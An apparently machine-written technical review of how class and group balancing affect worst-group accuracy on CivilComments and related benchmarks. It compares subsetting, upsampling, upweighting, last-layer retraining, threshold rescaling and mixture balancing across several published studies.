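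The theory shows which way the boundary moves, but it does not readily explain the size of the effects. Normally distributed data are separable in this setting only if the class centres are so far apart that almost no test example falls on the wrong side of the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues put the worst-class error at around $1/p$ with subsetting and between $1/p$ and $1/m$ without it. With the class sizes of CivilComments, even $1/m$ is only 0.003%, whereas real classifiers get tens of per cent of their worst group wrong.

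The experiments also don't establish whether the tails matter. Chaudhuri and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on Waterbirds and CelebA, then refitted its last layer on a group-balanced subset. WGA rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they kept only the four directions in which the features vary most, a setting closer to the low-dimensional theory. The features had visible tails, but group balancing also removes the correlation between attribute and class, so by the Bayes argument, WGA should rise with any kind of tail. A test that changed the tails while keeping the group sizes fixed would distinguish the two explanations. The experiments also didn't cover CivilComments or balancing only the classes.

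### Why reweighting can have no effect

Upweighting and upsampling are meant to correct imbalance as subsetting does, but without discarding data. On separable data they eventually stop working, because they change the weight of each example but not its position.

The reason is visible in the loss. Let $z = y f(x)$ be the margin of an example, with $y$ equal to 1 for toxic and $-1$ for non-toxic, so that $z$ is positive when the prediction is correct. For large margins the logistic loss is almost exactly $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by a weight $\omega$ gives

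$$\omega e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln \omega)}$$

A weight of 7.8 on toxic comments is equivalent to subtracting 2.06 from their margins. On overlapping data, this is the correction given by Bayes' rule, and it persists as training continues. On separable data, scaling up all the margins always lowers the loss, so they grow without limit. A fixed difference of 2.06 matters when margins are around 3 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds, so the boundary converges to the same maximum-margin solution whatever the weights.

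This convergence is slow. According to *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, the distance to the maximum-margin solution usually shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Weights can therefore still affect the trained classifier if training stops early enough.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for the same behaviour in neural networks, which the proof does not cover. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The class weights had a strong effect at first, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point, so the class weights mattered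 no more than the starting point did. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers also use on CivilComments, to recognize paraphrases.

A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) restored part of the effect. This is expected from the argument above, because the penalty stops the margins from growing indefinitely. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that weights affect predictions mainly early in training.

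Group weights have the same problem. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing size on CelebA, weighting all groups equally. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest networks fitted all the training data, and their worst-group error exceeded 60%.

"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proposes that a large model can classify the majority groups by the spurious feature and memorize the few exceptions. The model learns this solution when it requires less memorization than using a noisy core feature would. In the paper's simulations, larger models had lower worst-group accuracy only if the majority groups were large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature. Subsampling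 the groups to equal size avoided the problem because it left no majority for which the spurious feature worked.

Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated dataset that has one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. A model trained with ERM used the spurious feature to classify the majority and the noise to memorize the minority. With group subsetting, the model used the core feature instead. Group reweighting had the same effect, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

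How far this applies to CivilComments depends on whether the model fits the training data completely. LaBonte and colleagues found that large BERT models reach 100% training accuracy on CivilComments after long training, but never do on MultiNLI. Weights also remain useful in some intermediate cases. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reports that they work when only the last layer is retrained, but that the best weights differ from the ratio of class frequencies and depend on how many dimensions the features effectively use.

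### Loss adjustments that survive long training

If constant shifts fade as margins grow, a correction that grows along with the margins should last. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three adjustments in what they call the vector-scaling loss:

$$\ell = \omega_g \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,\iota_g - \Delta_g\, y f(x)}\right)$$

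For each class or group $g$, $\omega_g$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ is an additive shift like the one in logit adjustment, and $\Delta_g$ multiplies the margin. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers on separable data, only $\Delta_g$ affects the final boundary. Halving $\Delta_g$ for a rare class doubles the margin that class must have relative to the others, which pushes the boundary away from the rare class.

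At the start of training, when all outputs are still zero, the multiplier $\Delta_g$ acts exactly like an ordinary weight, so a small value gives the rare class less influence. The additive shift can compensate for this, which is why Kini and colleagues keep both.

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, extend the analysis to spurious correlations. In their data, core features depend on the label and spurious features depend on an attribute. Majority examples are those whose attribute agrees with the label, and $\tau$ is now the ratio of majority to minority examples.

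They prove that with weights and additive shifts alone, worst-group error cannot fall below a level that rises with $\tau$ and with the strength of the spurious features. If the spurious features are as strong as the core ones and the imbalance is severe, the error stays above a constant no matter how many dimensions the model has. Logit adjustment built into the loss therefore fails to correct the tilt in this setting, even with separate shifts for each group. They also prove that with multipliers proportional to each group's share of the data, the error approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, at any imbalance ratio.

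The positive result requires group labels in training, since the multipliers differ by group. It also requires the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the number of training examples. For CivilComments that square is about 72 billion, while the standard BERT model has 109 million parameters in total, so the theorem does not cover the kind of model that researchers train on CivilComments. Behnia and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof and expect a weaker one to be enough.

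### What may remain after balancing

In the worked example, group balancing gives every group the same accuracy because the groups differ only in size. Real groups may also differ in how varied their examples are. If one group's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, its accuracy with the threshold at zero would be 79.8% instead of 84.1%, even with all groups weighted equally.

LaBonte and colleagues looked for such differences in the features that a trained network passes to its last layer. For each group, they computed the covariance matrix of these features, which describes how much they vary and in which directions. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix, $\lambda_1$, is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. They then compared the smaller and the larger group within each class $y$:

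$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{smaller group in } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{larger group in } y)}$$

Even after the models were trained with the best class-balancing method for each dataset, the smaller group in each class had at least as great a spread as the larger group. This held in all four datasets, except in one training run on CelebA. In CivilComments, the smaller groups are non-toxic comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that don't. LaBonte and colleagues call this pattern spectral imbalance. It appears only within classes, since the larger group of one class can have a greater spread than the smaller group of another. In CivilComments and CelebA, the rare class as a whole also had larger eigenvalues than the common one, so toxic comments may remain harder to classify even after class balancing.

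Whether spectral imbalance causes any errors is uncertain. In all three runs on CivilComments, the class with the higher ratio also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups, as it did on CelebA. But with only two classes, three matches would happen by chance one time in eight. The group with the largest eigenvalue did not always have the lowest accuracy. A large spread does harm only if it runs across the decision boundary, and $\lambda_1$ measures spread along the direction where it is greatest, which may be parallel to the boundary. The features also come from a network that had already trained on unequal groups, so the greater spread could result from that imbalance rather than be a separate cause of error. LaBonte and colleagues claim only that spectral imbalance may worsen the disparities.

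## How much does class balancing achieve, and what does group balancing add?

On the four-group version of CivilComments, balancing the classes raises worst-group accuracy (WGA) almost as much as balancing the groups does. In an older comparison, probably scored on sixteen groups, class balancing accounted for a little under 60% of the gain. The two estimates come from different training procedures and different versions of the benchmark.

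### Balancing the data for the whole network

Idrissi and colleagues made the older comparison in 2021. They fine-tuned all of BERT with ERM and with several balancing methods. For each method they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) and trained five networks with each combination. They then kept the combination and stopping point with the highest WGA on the validation set. Their test results, with standard deviations over the five runs, were:

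| Method | Needs group labels in training | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9 ± 1.2 |
| Group subsetting | Yes | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 72.0 ± 1.9 |

Class-balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points over ERM, and group-balanced sampling raised it by another 4.5, so class balancing accounts for 58% of the total gain. Both gains are too large to be explained by variation between runs. Group DRO, which keeps adjusting the weight of each group during training, did no better than giving the groups equal weight. Class subsetting did much worse than class-balanced sampling, so the 58% figure applies only to sampling.

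The gain from class balancing also depends on careful tuning. Among the five best hyperparameter combinations for each method, test WGA ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% for class-balanced sampling, compared with 60.4% to 61.3% for ERM and 71.4% to 72.0% for group-balanced sampling. With a less thorough search, Idrissi and colleagues could easily have found no gain from class balancing. Their search also used group labels in the validation set, even for methods that don't need them in training.

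### How last-layer retraining works

Later work on CivilComments often balances the data only for the network's last layer. BERT converts each comment $x$ into a list of 768 numbers, its features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer combines them into a score for each class $y$:

$$f_y(x) = w_y^\top \phi(x) + b_y$$

Last-layer retraining has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on the training set in the ordinary way.
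2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that the features no longer change.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one on held-out comments, using their features as inputs.

The third step is ordinary logistic regression. It fits about 1,500 of BERT's 109 million parameters, so it takes little computing time.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) uses "last-layer retraining" for retraining on any held-out data, however unbalanced. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the special case with a group-balanced retraining set. The original version of DFR takes half of the validation set, keeps every example from the smallest group and randomly cuts the other groups to the same size. It then fits the last layer with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, repeats this for ten random subsets and averages the results. It uses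 the other half of the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty.

DFR assumes that an ERM network learns the core features even when it relies on spurious ones, and that its main fault is giving the spurious ones too much weight in the last layer. Group-balanced data should correct this, because the spurious attribute doesn't predict the class in such data. Hill and colleagues note that the assumption still lacks substantial theoretical justification.

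Last-layer retraining helps separate the two imbalances whether or not the assumption holds. Researchers can retrain only the last layer of the same network on differently balanced data, so any difference in worst-group accuracy comes from that layer.

### Class-balanced and group-balanced retraining

In their 2023 paper, LaBonte and colleagues made this comparison on the four-group version. Their retraining set for CivilComments was half of the validation set, or 22,590 comments. They balanced it by sampling, so they did not have to discard any comments, and averaged three runs:

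| Retraining set | CivilComments | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 57.6 | 41.9 | 88.0 | 64.6 |
| Class-balanced | 80.4 | 73.7 | 92.6 | 64.7 |
| Group-balanced (DFR) | 81.8 | 87.0 | 92.4 | 70.8 |
| Share of the gain due to class balancing | 94% | 71% | 105% | 2% |

The last row is the gain from class balancing divided by the gain from group balancing. On CivilComments, class balancing raises worst-group accuracy by 22.8 points and group balancing raises it by 24.2, so class balancing achieves 94% of the gain from group balancing. On CelebA, the gains are 31.8 and 45.1 points.

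The other two datasets serve as checks. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing should have no effect, and it changes WGA by 0.1 points. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is already split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The scores for class balancing and group balancing differ by only 0.2 points.

LaBonte and colleagues also give a different 94% figure, which is the WGA of class-balanced retraining as a share of DFR's, averaged over the four datasets. Unbalanced retraining reaches 76% on the same basis, so this ratio is a poor measure of how much of the improvement comes from class balancing. The poster for *Saving a Split for Last-Layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, a workshop version of the work by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, gives the same ratio and attributes a "significant"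 part of DFR's gain to class balancing alone.

Group balancing adds 1.4 points of worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, which is within the noise, since the standard deviations are 0.8 points for class-balanced retraining and 1.6 for group-balanced retraining (DFR). When LaBonte and colleagues balanced the retraining set by subsetting instead, class balancing did better, with a worst-group accuracy of 80.2% compared with 79.2% for group balancing. On CelebA, group balancing added more than 13 points with either technique.

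These scores all come from retraining a network that had already been through class-balanced training, but that earlier training matters little. When retraining started from an ordinary ERM network, WGA was 54.7% without balancing and 78.4% with class balancing.

The choice of baseline matters more. LaBonte and colleagues also compared class-balanced retraining with class-balanced training of the whole network, which had a WGA of only 61.4%, 19 points lower. Hill and colleagues attribute much of that difference to a poor baseline, because class-balanced sampling can make a fully trained network worse on CivilComments. Their criticism does not affect the comparison between retraining sets. Class balancing's share of the gain also changes little, to 92%, if the baseline is ordinary ERM, which has a WGA of 63.8%.

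Hill and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explicit group balancing still brings consistent improvements. But they compare class-balanced ERM with group-balanced DFR, which differ in training procedure as well as balance, so the comparison does not isolate what group balancing adds to class balancing.

Both kinds of balancing lower average accuracy. ERM averaged 92.0% on CivilComments, class-balanced retraining 87.1% and DFR 87.5%. The 4.9-point drop from ERM to class-balanced retraining is about 6,600 additional errors on the test set. The retrained model catches more toxic comments, so the additional errors must be harmless comments that it flags as toxic. A lower threshold for toxicity should have this effect.

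### Varying the amount of worst-group data

LaBonte and colleagues also tested how much group balance matters once the classes are equal. They started with a group-balanced retraining set and replaced some examples from the group on which ERM did worst with the same number of examples from the same class without the spurious attribute. This kept the size of the set and the balance between the classes constant.

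On CelebA, for example, the full set has 92 examples from each group. The set with a quarter of the worst-group data has 23 blond men, 161 blond women, 92 non-blond men and 92 non-blond women. On CivilComments, the worst group was toxic comments that mention an identity. By the same rules, the full set would have about 528 comments per group, and the worst group would have 132 at 25% and 13 at 2.5%.

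| Worst-group data included | CivilComments WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM, no retraining) | 63.8 | 44.1 |
| 2.5% | 75.3 | 61.1 |
| 25% | 75.5 | 78.2 |
| 50% | 75.8 | 83.7 |
| 100% | 76.1 | 88.7 |

On CivilComments, retraining with the first quarter of the worst-group data achieved 95% of the full gain over ERM, compared with 77% on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues report an average of 67% across all four datasets, but their figures for the individual datasets average about 56%. Neither average describes CivilComments well, because retraining achieved nearly all of the gain there with 2.5% of the data.

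That is surprising because only about 1% of the toxic comments in this retraining set mention an identity, compared with half of the non-toxic ones. A last layer that relied on identity mentions would treat them as a sign that a comment is harmless, and would miss many toxic comments that contain one. But after retraining on only about 13 toxic comments that mention an identity, the models still caught at least 75% of such comments on average. This follows from their WGA, which is the lowest accuracy of any group.

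The last layer therefore seems to make little use of whether a comment mentions an identity. This may be because the merged attribute covers eight very different identities, which may not share a feature that a linear layer can easily pick out. On CelebA, where the attribute is gender, the same change in the data lowered WGA by 27.6 points.

The scores on CivilComments had a standard deviation of about five points over three runs, so the exact values are uncertain. But the spread was nearly the same at every percentage, which suggests that it came from differences between the original networks. The flat trend is probably more reliable than any single score.

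### Which group is the worst?

Toxic comments that mention an identity are a surprising worst group, because they outnumber toxic comments that don't mention one. If accuracy depended only on group size, the smaller group would have lower accuracy.

A classifier that relies on identity mentions should also catch more of the toxic comments that contain them. According to *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), about 28% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments, so an ERM classifier might learn to predict toxicity from identity mentions. In the worked example based on Bayes' rule, the unbalanced classifier caught a larger share of the toxic comments that mention an identity than of those that don't.

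LaBonte and colleagues used ERM results to identify the worst group. Where two groups did about equally badly, as on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, they varied both. On CivilComments they varied only toxic comments that mention an identity, so toxic comments that don't mention one must have had noticeably higher accuracy. They show the four groups' accuracies only as curves over training, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

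The published per-group accuracies for the sixteen-group version are more precise, but they leave out toxic comments that mention no identity. They show large differences between identities. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues correctly flagged a far larger share of the toxic comments that mention Black people than of those that mention Christians, which fits a classifier that has learned to associate mentions of Black people with toxicity. The four-group version merges the identities and averages over such differences, so its score could hide a shortcut that applies to only some identities.

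What this means for the explanation based on rarity depends on which kind of rarity is at issue:

- **Rarity of the toxic class.** This explanation survives. The worst group is toxic, and class balancing raises its accuracy a great deal.
- **Rarity of a group within its class.** This cannot explain why the larger of the two toxic groups does worse.

Something other than group size must make toxic comments about identities harder to recognize. They may express hostility through stereotypes or insinuation more often than through open insults, or raters may disagree about them more. These experiments do not directly support either explanation, but if either is correct, the worked example is wrong to assume that the groups in a class differ only in size.

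Which group is worst also helps to explain why group balancing adds so little. With balanced classes, toxic comments that mention an identity already have 29% of the training weight. Group balancing reduces this to 25%, so it should, if anything, slightly lower accuracy on that group. Harmless comments that mention an identity gain the most weight, going from 19% to 25%. Group balancing can therefore raise WGA only if class balancing has made another group the worst, as it did in the worked example.

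### Moving only the threshold

If class imbalance mainly puts the threshold in the wrong place, moving the threshold of a finished model should recover much of the gain. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, tested this on CivilComments with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the eight separate identities. They multiplied the model's score for each class by a constant and predicted the class with the highest product. With two classes, only the ratio $s$ of the constants matters. If $p$ is the model's probability that a comment is toxic, it flags the comment when

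$$s\,p > 1 - p, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+s}$$

A ratio of 7.8, the class ratio in CivilComments, would lower the threshold from 50% to about 11%. This would be the same as logit adjustment with $\tau = 1$. Seo and Han instead searched for the constants that gave the highest WGA on the validation set, then applied them to the test set. The averages over three runs were:

| Training method | WGA as trained | WGA after rescaling |
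|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| Group reweighting | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 67.7 | 68.8 |

Moving ERM's threshold by rescaling raised its worst-group accuracy by 11 points without retraining. When all three methods were rescaled, group reweighting's lead over ERM fell from 10.2 points to 0.5, and Group DRO's fell from 13.2 to 3.3. Most of the benefit of training with group labels therefore came from a better threshold. Rescaled Group DRO had the best of the six results, and rescaling ERM achieved 77% of Group DRO's total gain over the original ERM.

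A more flexible version of the method sorted comments into 20 clusters by their features and used a separate threshold for each cluster. It raised ERM's WGA to 67.0%, only 1.5 points more than a single threshold. Separate thresholds could correct biases against particular kinds of comment, so the small difference suggests either that these biases matter less than the overall threshold or that the clusters do not capture them.

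But 77% probably overstates the contribution of class imbalance. Seo and Han chose the threshold using group labels, so it can also compensate for other reasons why a group does badly. In their CelebA results, giving the classes equal weight in training raised WGA from 34.5% to 70.6%, while rescaling ERM to move the threshold raised it to 82.8%. Group reweighting reached 88.6%. Class balancing thus achieved 67% of the gain from group reweighting, close to the 71% in the retraining experiment, but moving the threshold achieved 89%. Seo and Han list no class-balanced result for CivilComments, so their results don't allow the same comparison there.

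### Why the estimates differ

Class balancing achieves 58% of the gain in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues and 94% in those of LaBonte and colleagues. Three differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

The two estimates may differ because they use different versions of the benchmark. With four groups, little imbalance remains after class balancing: no group has more than about 1.7 times the weight of another. With sixteen groups, some identities are still much rarer than others, which leaves more for group balancing to correct. Seo and Han's 77%, which also comes from separate identities, lies between the two estimates and probably overstates the role of class imbalance, which fits the idea that class balancing's share is lower with sixteen groups. This explanation holds only if Idrissi and colleagues scored sixteen groups, which is likely but not certain.

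**Layers trained on balanced data.** Idrissi and colleagues balanced the data for the whole network, which can memorize its training examples and so weaken the effect of balancing. A last layer with about 1,500 parameters has far less capacity to memorize 22,590 comments. But this difference cannot be the whole explanation, because class balancing has also worked well on whole networks trained with early stopping. LaBonte and colleagues cite earlier four-group results for such networks, in which class-balanced sampling had a WGA of 78.9% and Group DRO 80.4%. Relative to their own ERM score of 63.8%, class balancing would achieve 91% of Group DRO's gain, though this figure is approximate because the scores come from separate experiments.

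**Tuning.** LaBonte and colleagues (2024) found that the WGA of a network trained with class-balanced sampling can collapse during long training. They note that Idrissi and colleagues avoided the collapse by tuning extensively with group labels. Without such tuning, class balancing can appear to have no benefit. In the 2023 experiments, which used fixed settings, training the whole network gave a WGA of 60.2% with class-balanced sampling and 63.8% without it. Hill and colleagues argue that last-layer retraining avoids this instability because it fits only a linear layer on fixed features.

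Tuning ERM can also reduce the total gain available from balancing. On CelebA, the tuned ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues had a WGA of 79.7%, compared with 44.1% for LaBonte and colleagues' untuned model, so even the better of the two group-balancing methods could add only about six points. On CivilComments, tuning did not help ERM in the same way, so a smaller total gain cannot explain the 58%.

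The benchmark version is therefore the most likely main reason for the gap between the two estimates, and tuning makes the lower estimate less reliable. Scoring the same class-balanced and group-balanced models on both the four-group and sixteen-group versions would show how much the version matters, but neither paper reports such a test.

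## Why does it matter how the classes are balanced?

Balancing the classes when fine-tuning all of BERT can raise worst-group accuracy (WGA) on CivilComments by more than ten points or not at all, depending on the balancing technique and the length of training. A researcher who chose badly could conclude that class imbalance hardly matters. The difference between techniques is surprising because the three common ones (subsetting, upsampling and upweighting) have the same objective in theory.

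### How the three techniques work

The training set has $n_T = 30{,}515$ toxic comments and $n_N = 238{,}523$ non-toxic ones. Subsetting discards non-toxic comments at random until 30,515 remain. This happens once, before training, so the network is never trained on the other 208,008.

Upsampling keeps every comment but changes how often each one enters a mini-batch, the small set of examples used for one training step. Each draw first picks a class, with equal probability for both, and then an example from that class:

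$$y \sim \text{Unif}(\mathcal{Y}), \qquad x \sim \hat{p}(\cdot \mid y)$$

Here $\hat{p}(\cdot \mid y)$ is uniform over the training comments in class $y$, so a given toxic comment is 7.8 times as likely to be drawn as a given non-toxic one.

Upweighting draws all comments equally often and changes the loss instead:

$$\gamma_y \, \ell(f(x), y), \qquad \gamma_T = \frac{n_N}{n_T} \approx 7.8, \quad \gamma_N = 1$$

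The names vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues call subsetting "subsampling" and upsampling "reweighting", and their results for class-balanced sampling are results for upsampling.

Upsampling and upweighting have the same expected loss, apart from a constant factor. Let $\bar\ell_T$ and $\bar\ell_N$ be the average losses on toxic and non-toxic comments, and $n$ the size of the training set. Upsampling gives each class half of the draws, so its expected loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\bar\ell_T + \bar\ell_N)$. For upweighting it is

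$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_T \, n_T \, \bar\ell_T + n_N \, \bar\ell_N\right) = \frac{n_N}{n}\left(\bar\ell_T + \bar\ell_N\right)$$

The second expression is 1.77 times the first, so the same model minimizes both. The two methods still produce different mini-batches. A batch of 32 contains an average of 16 toxic comments with upsampling, but between three and four with upweighting. Upweighting counts each toxic comment 7.8 times, and about one of its batches in fifty contains none.

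Subsetting also has the same average loss over all possible subsets. LaBonte and colleagues cite a proof that, with unlimited data, subsetting and upsampling the groups lead to the same solution. But BERT has about 400 times as many parameters as CivilComments has training comments, so the proof is weak evidence of what happens in practice.

### Collapse during training

LaBonte and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments with each balancing technique and without balancing. They trained each version three times for 20 epochs (passes through the data), until the training loss was about 0.001, and did not stop early. For the image datasets, they used ConvNeXt-V2, a pretrained image network.

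On CivilComments and CelebA, upsampling and upweighting improved worst-group accuracy at first, but it then fell during training until it was no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues call this "catastrophic collapse". Zhang (2025), one of LaBonte's co-authors, reports in the master's thesis *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* that subsetting remained stable on both datasets.

Unusually long training may have contributed to the collapse on CelebA, where the networks trained for about three times as many steps as is standard. It cannot explain the collapse on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues doubled both the usual batch size and number of epochs, which left the number of steps unchanged.

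They say Idrissi and colleagues saw such a collapse only in simulated data. But Idrissi and colleagues also describe it on the real benchmarks, where the worst-group accuracy of class-balanced and group-balanced sampling peaked early and then declined.

### What causes the collapse?

LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits the smaller group within the rare class because upsampling repeats its few examples so often. If an epoch has as many draws as the training set has comments, the network trains on each toxic comment an average of 4.4 times per epoch and each non-toxic comment 0.56 times. Over 20 epochs, that is 88 and 11 times. The network can then memorize the wording of the toxic comments and still miss new ones.

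On CivilComments, this explanation fits the toxic class as a whole better than it fits either of the two toxic groups. Class-balanced upsampling repeats every toxic comment equally often, whether or not the comment mentions an identity, and the larger toxic group is only 1.4 times the size of the smaller one.

The effect of loss weights fades during training on separable data, as the section on how imbalance harms a classifier describes. Once the network has memorized the toxic comments, their loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by 7.8 changes little. This fading would also return WGA to its unbalanced level, and it is compatible with the other explanation.

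Whatever the cause, the collapse seems to leave the network's features usable and to affect mainly how the last layer uses them. In the 2023 retraining experiments, class-balanced retraining of the last layer worked slightly better from networks trained with class-balanced upsampling than from ordinary ERM networks. Hill and colleagues also found that class-balanced retraining could match the best class-balanced network even when it started from a collapsed network.

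### Group balancing can collapse too

Using group labels to balance the groups does not prevent the collapse. Hill and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on CivilComments and ResNet-50 on CelebA. Group-balanced upsampling and upweighting both lost much of their WGA during training on each dataset, just as the class-balanced versions had. The group imbalance that class balancing leaves behind is therefore probably not the cause.

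The same experiments make it doubtful that repetition alone causes the collapse. Hill and colleagues report no collapse for upsampling on Waterbirds, although group-balanced upsampling shows the network each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 21 times per epoch, or more than 2,000 times over 100 epochs. On CivilComments, the same method shows the network each comment in the smallest group about 106 times over 20 epochs.

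MultiNLI is another exception. Upweighting the groups lowered WGA there during training, but upsampling them did not, although the two methods have the same expected loss. Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting puts too much weight on noisy signals from the small groups. Differences between mini-batches may also contribute. The smallest MultiNLI group appears in only about one batch in five, and equal group weights make an example from it count 44 times as much as one from the largest group.

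### What early stopping does

Stopping early limits how often the network trains on each toxic comment. LaBonte and colleagues note that well-tuned early stopping appears to mitigate the collapse. Idrissi and colleagues' results depended on early stopping. They trained for at most seven epochs on CivilComments, and their best model with class-balanced sampling stopped after 4.2 epochs on average, having trained on each toxic comment about 19 times.

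Idrissi and colleagues also point out that early-stopped upsampling resembles subsetting, because the network has not yet seen much of the larger class. After $k$ draws from a class with $N$ examples, the expected share of the class that has come up at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}$$

On CivilComments, one epoch of class-balanced upsampling covers 99% of the toxic comments and 43% of the non-toxic ones. Idrissi and colleagues chose to stop after 4.2 epochs. By then, upsampling has covered 91% of the non-toxic comments, so it has little resemblance to subsampling, which discards most of them.

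They also measured how much each method depends on regularization, meaning early stopping and a penalty on large weights. With no early stopping and a weak penalty, average WGA over the four datasets fell by 12 points for group-balanced sampling and 6.5 for class-balanced sampling. It fell by 1.5 points for group subsetting but 8.5 for class subsetting, so discarding data does not always make training stable.

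### When subsetting hurts

Subsetting avoids repetition, but it can remove most of a small group. LaBonte and colleagues found that this happens when the larger class contains a small group. In Waterbirds, the larger class is landbirds, and only 184 of its 3,682 training images have a water background. Cutting the class to the size of the waterbird class leaves about 56 of those 184 images. The network could learn from these images not to rely on the background, and subsetting lowered WGA on this dataset.

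The small group in CelebA is blond men, who belong to the rare class. Subsetting keeps all 1,387 of them and more than triples their share of the data. The larger class, people who are not blond, is split almost evenly between women and men, so neither group becomes small. Subsetting was the best class-balancing technique on CelebA, with a WGA of 74.1%.

By this rule, subsetting should be safe on the four-group version of CivilComments. It keeps every toxic comment and leaves about 11,600 non-toxic comments that mention an identity. If each identity were its own group, the smallest non-toxic groups would shrink much further, to about an eighth of their original size.

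### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards some of the larger class and upsamples what remains. On CivilComments, it works as follows:

1. Choose a ratio $r$ of non-toxic to toxic comments, between 1 and the original 7.8.
2. Keep all 30,515 toxic comments and a random selection of $r \times 30{,}515$ non-toxic ones. This subset stays fixed during training.
3. Train on the subset with class-balanced upsampling, so that each mini-batch is half toxic on average.

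A ratio of 1 is ordinary subsetting, and 7.8 is ordinary upsampling. The best ratio on CivilComments was 3:1. It keeps 122,060 comments, twice as many as subsetting, and shows the network each toxic comment twice per epoch, compared with 4.4 times under upsampling. LaBonte and colleagues could also have found this ratio without group labels, as the section on the selection set explains.

With this ratio, WGA on CivilComments was 77.6%, higher than with any of the three standard techniques. Mixture balancing also did best on Waterbirds, where a 2:1 ratio gave 81.1%. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat subsetting.

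On CivilComments, a network trained to completion with mixture balancing does much better than other networks trained to completion, but class-balanced sampling with early stopping can do as well (78.9%, from the previous section). The advantage of mixture balancing is that it depends less on stopping at the right time.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried drawing the classes in the chosen ratio from the full dataset, without discarding any comments. This version did worse and showed a similar collapse, which they attribute to mini-batches that are still imbalanced. At 3:1, it would show the network each toxic comment 2.2 times per epoch, almost as rarely as mixture balancing does. Repeating toxic comments less often therefore does not fully explain why mixture balancing succeeds. Shorter training may be part of the reason, because 20 epochs on a smaller dataset take fewer steps.

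### Why did class subsetting fail for Idrissi and colleagues?

The good results for subsetting conflict with those of Idrissi and colleagues, who advise against using it to balance classes. On CivilComments it had the lowest WGA of all the methods they tested, ten points below ERM:

| Method | CivilComments | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.3 | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 |
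| Class-balanced sampling | 67.5 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 |
| Class subsetting | 51.2 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Group subsetting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 |

They suggest that a random subset may contain no examples of the worst group. This cannot have happened on CivilComments, because class subsetting keeps every toxic comment and about 13% of the non-toxic ones. Even a non-toxic group of only 1,000 comments would have around 128 left.

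The amount of discarded data does not explain the result either, since group subsetting discards even more and scored 20.6 points higher.

A more obvious difference from the experiments of LaBonte and colleagues is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best class-subsetting model of Idrissi and colleagues used a rate of 0.001, a hundred times the rate LaBonte and colleagues used. But class-balanced sampling and group DRO did far better at the same rate. Class subsetting also did poorly at a lower rate. The mean and standard deviation that Idrissi and colleagues report for its five best settings imply that one of the five used the same rate as LaBonte and colleagues, and all five scored between 49.2% and 51.2%.

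Training length is also an unlikely cause. Idrissi and colleagues allowed seven epochs instead of 20, but class subsetting reached its best validation score after 3.8 epochs on average. Longer training would have helped only if worst-group accuracy had risen again later.

The choice of scored groups could explain more. Idrissi and colleagues probably scored the eight identities separately, which gives sixteen groups when each is split by class. Class balancing makes a classifier more likely to label any comment toxic, and this lowers accuracy most on non-toxic comments about the identities that appear most often in toxic ones. With sixteen groups, such an overcorrection could push WGA below that of ERM.

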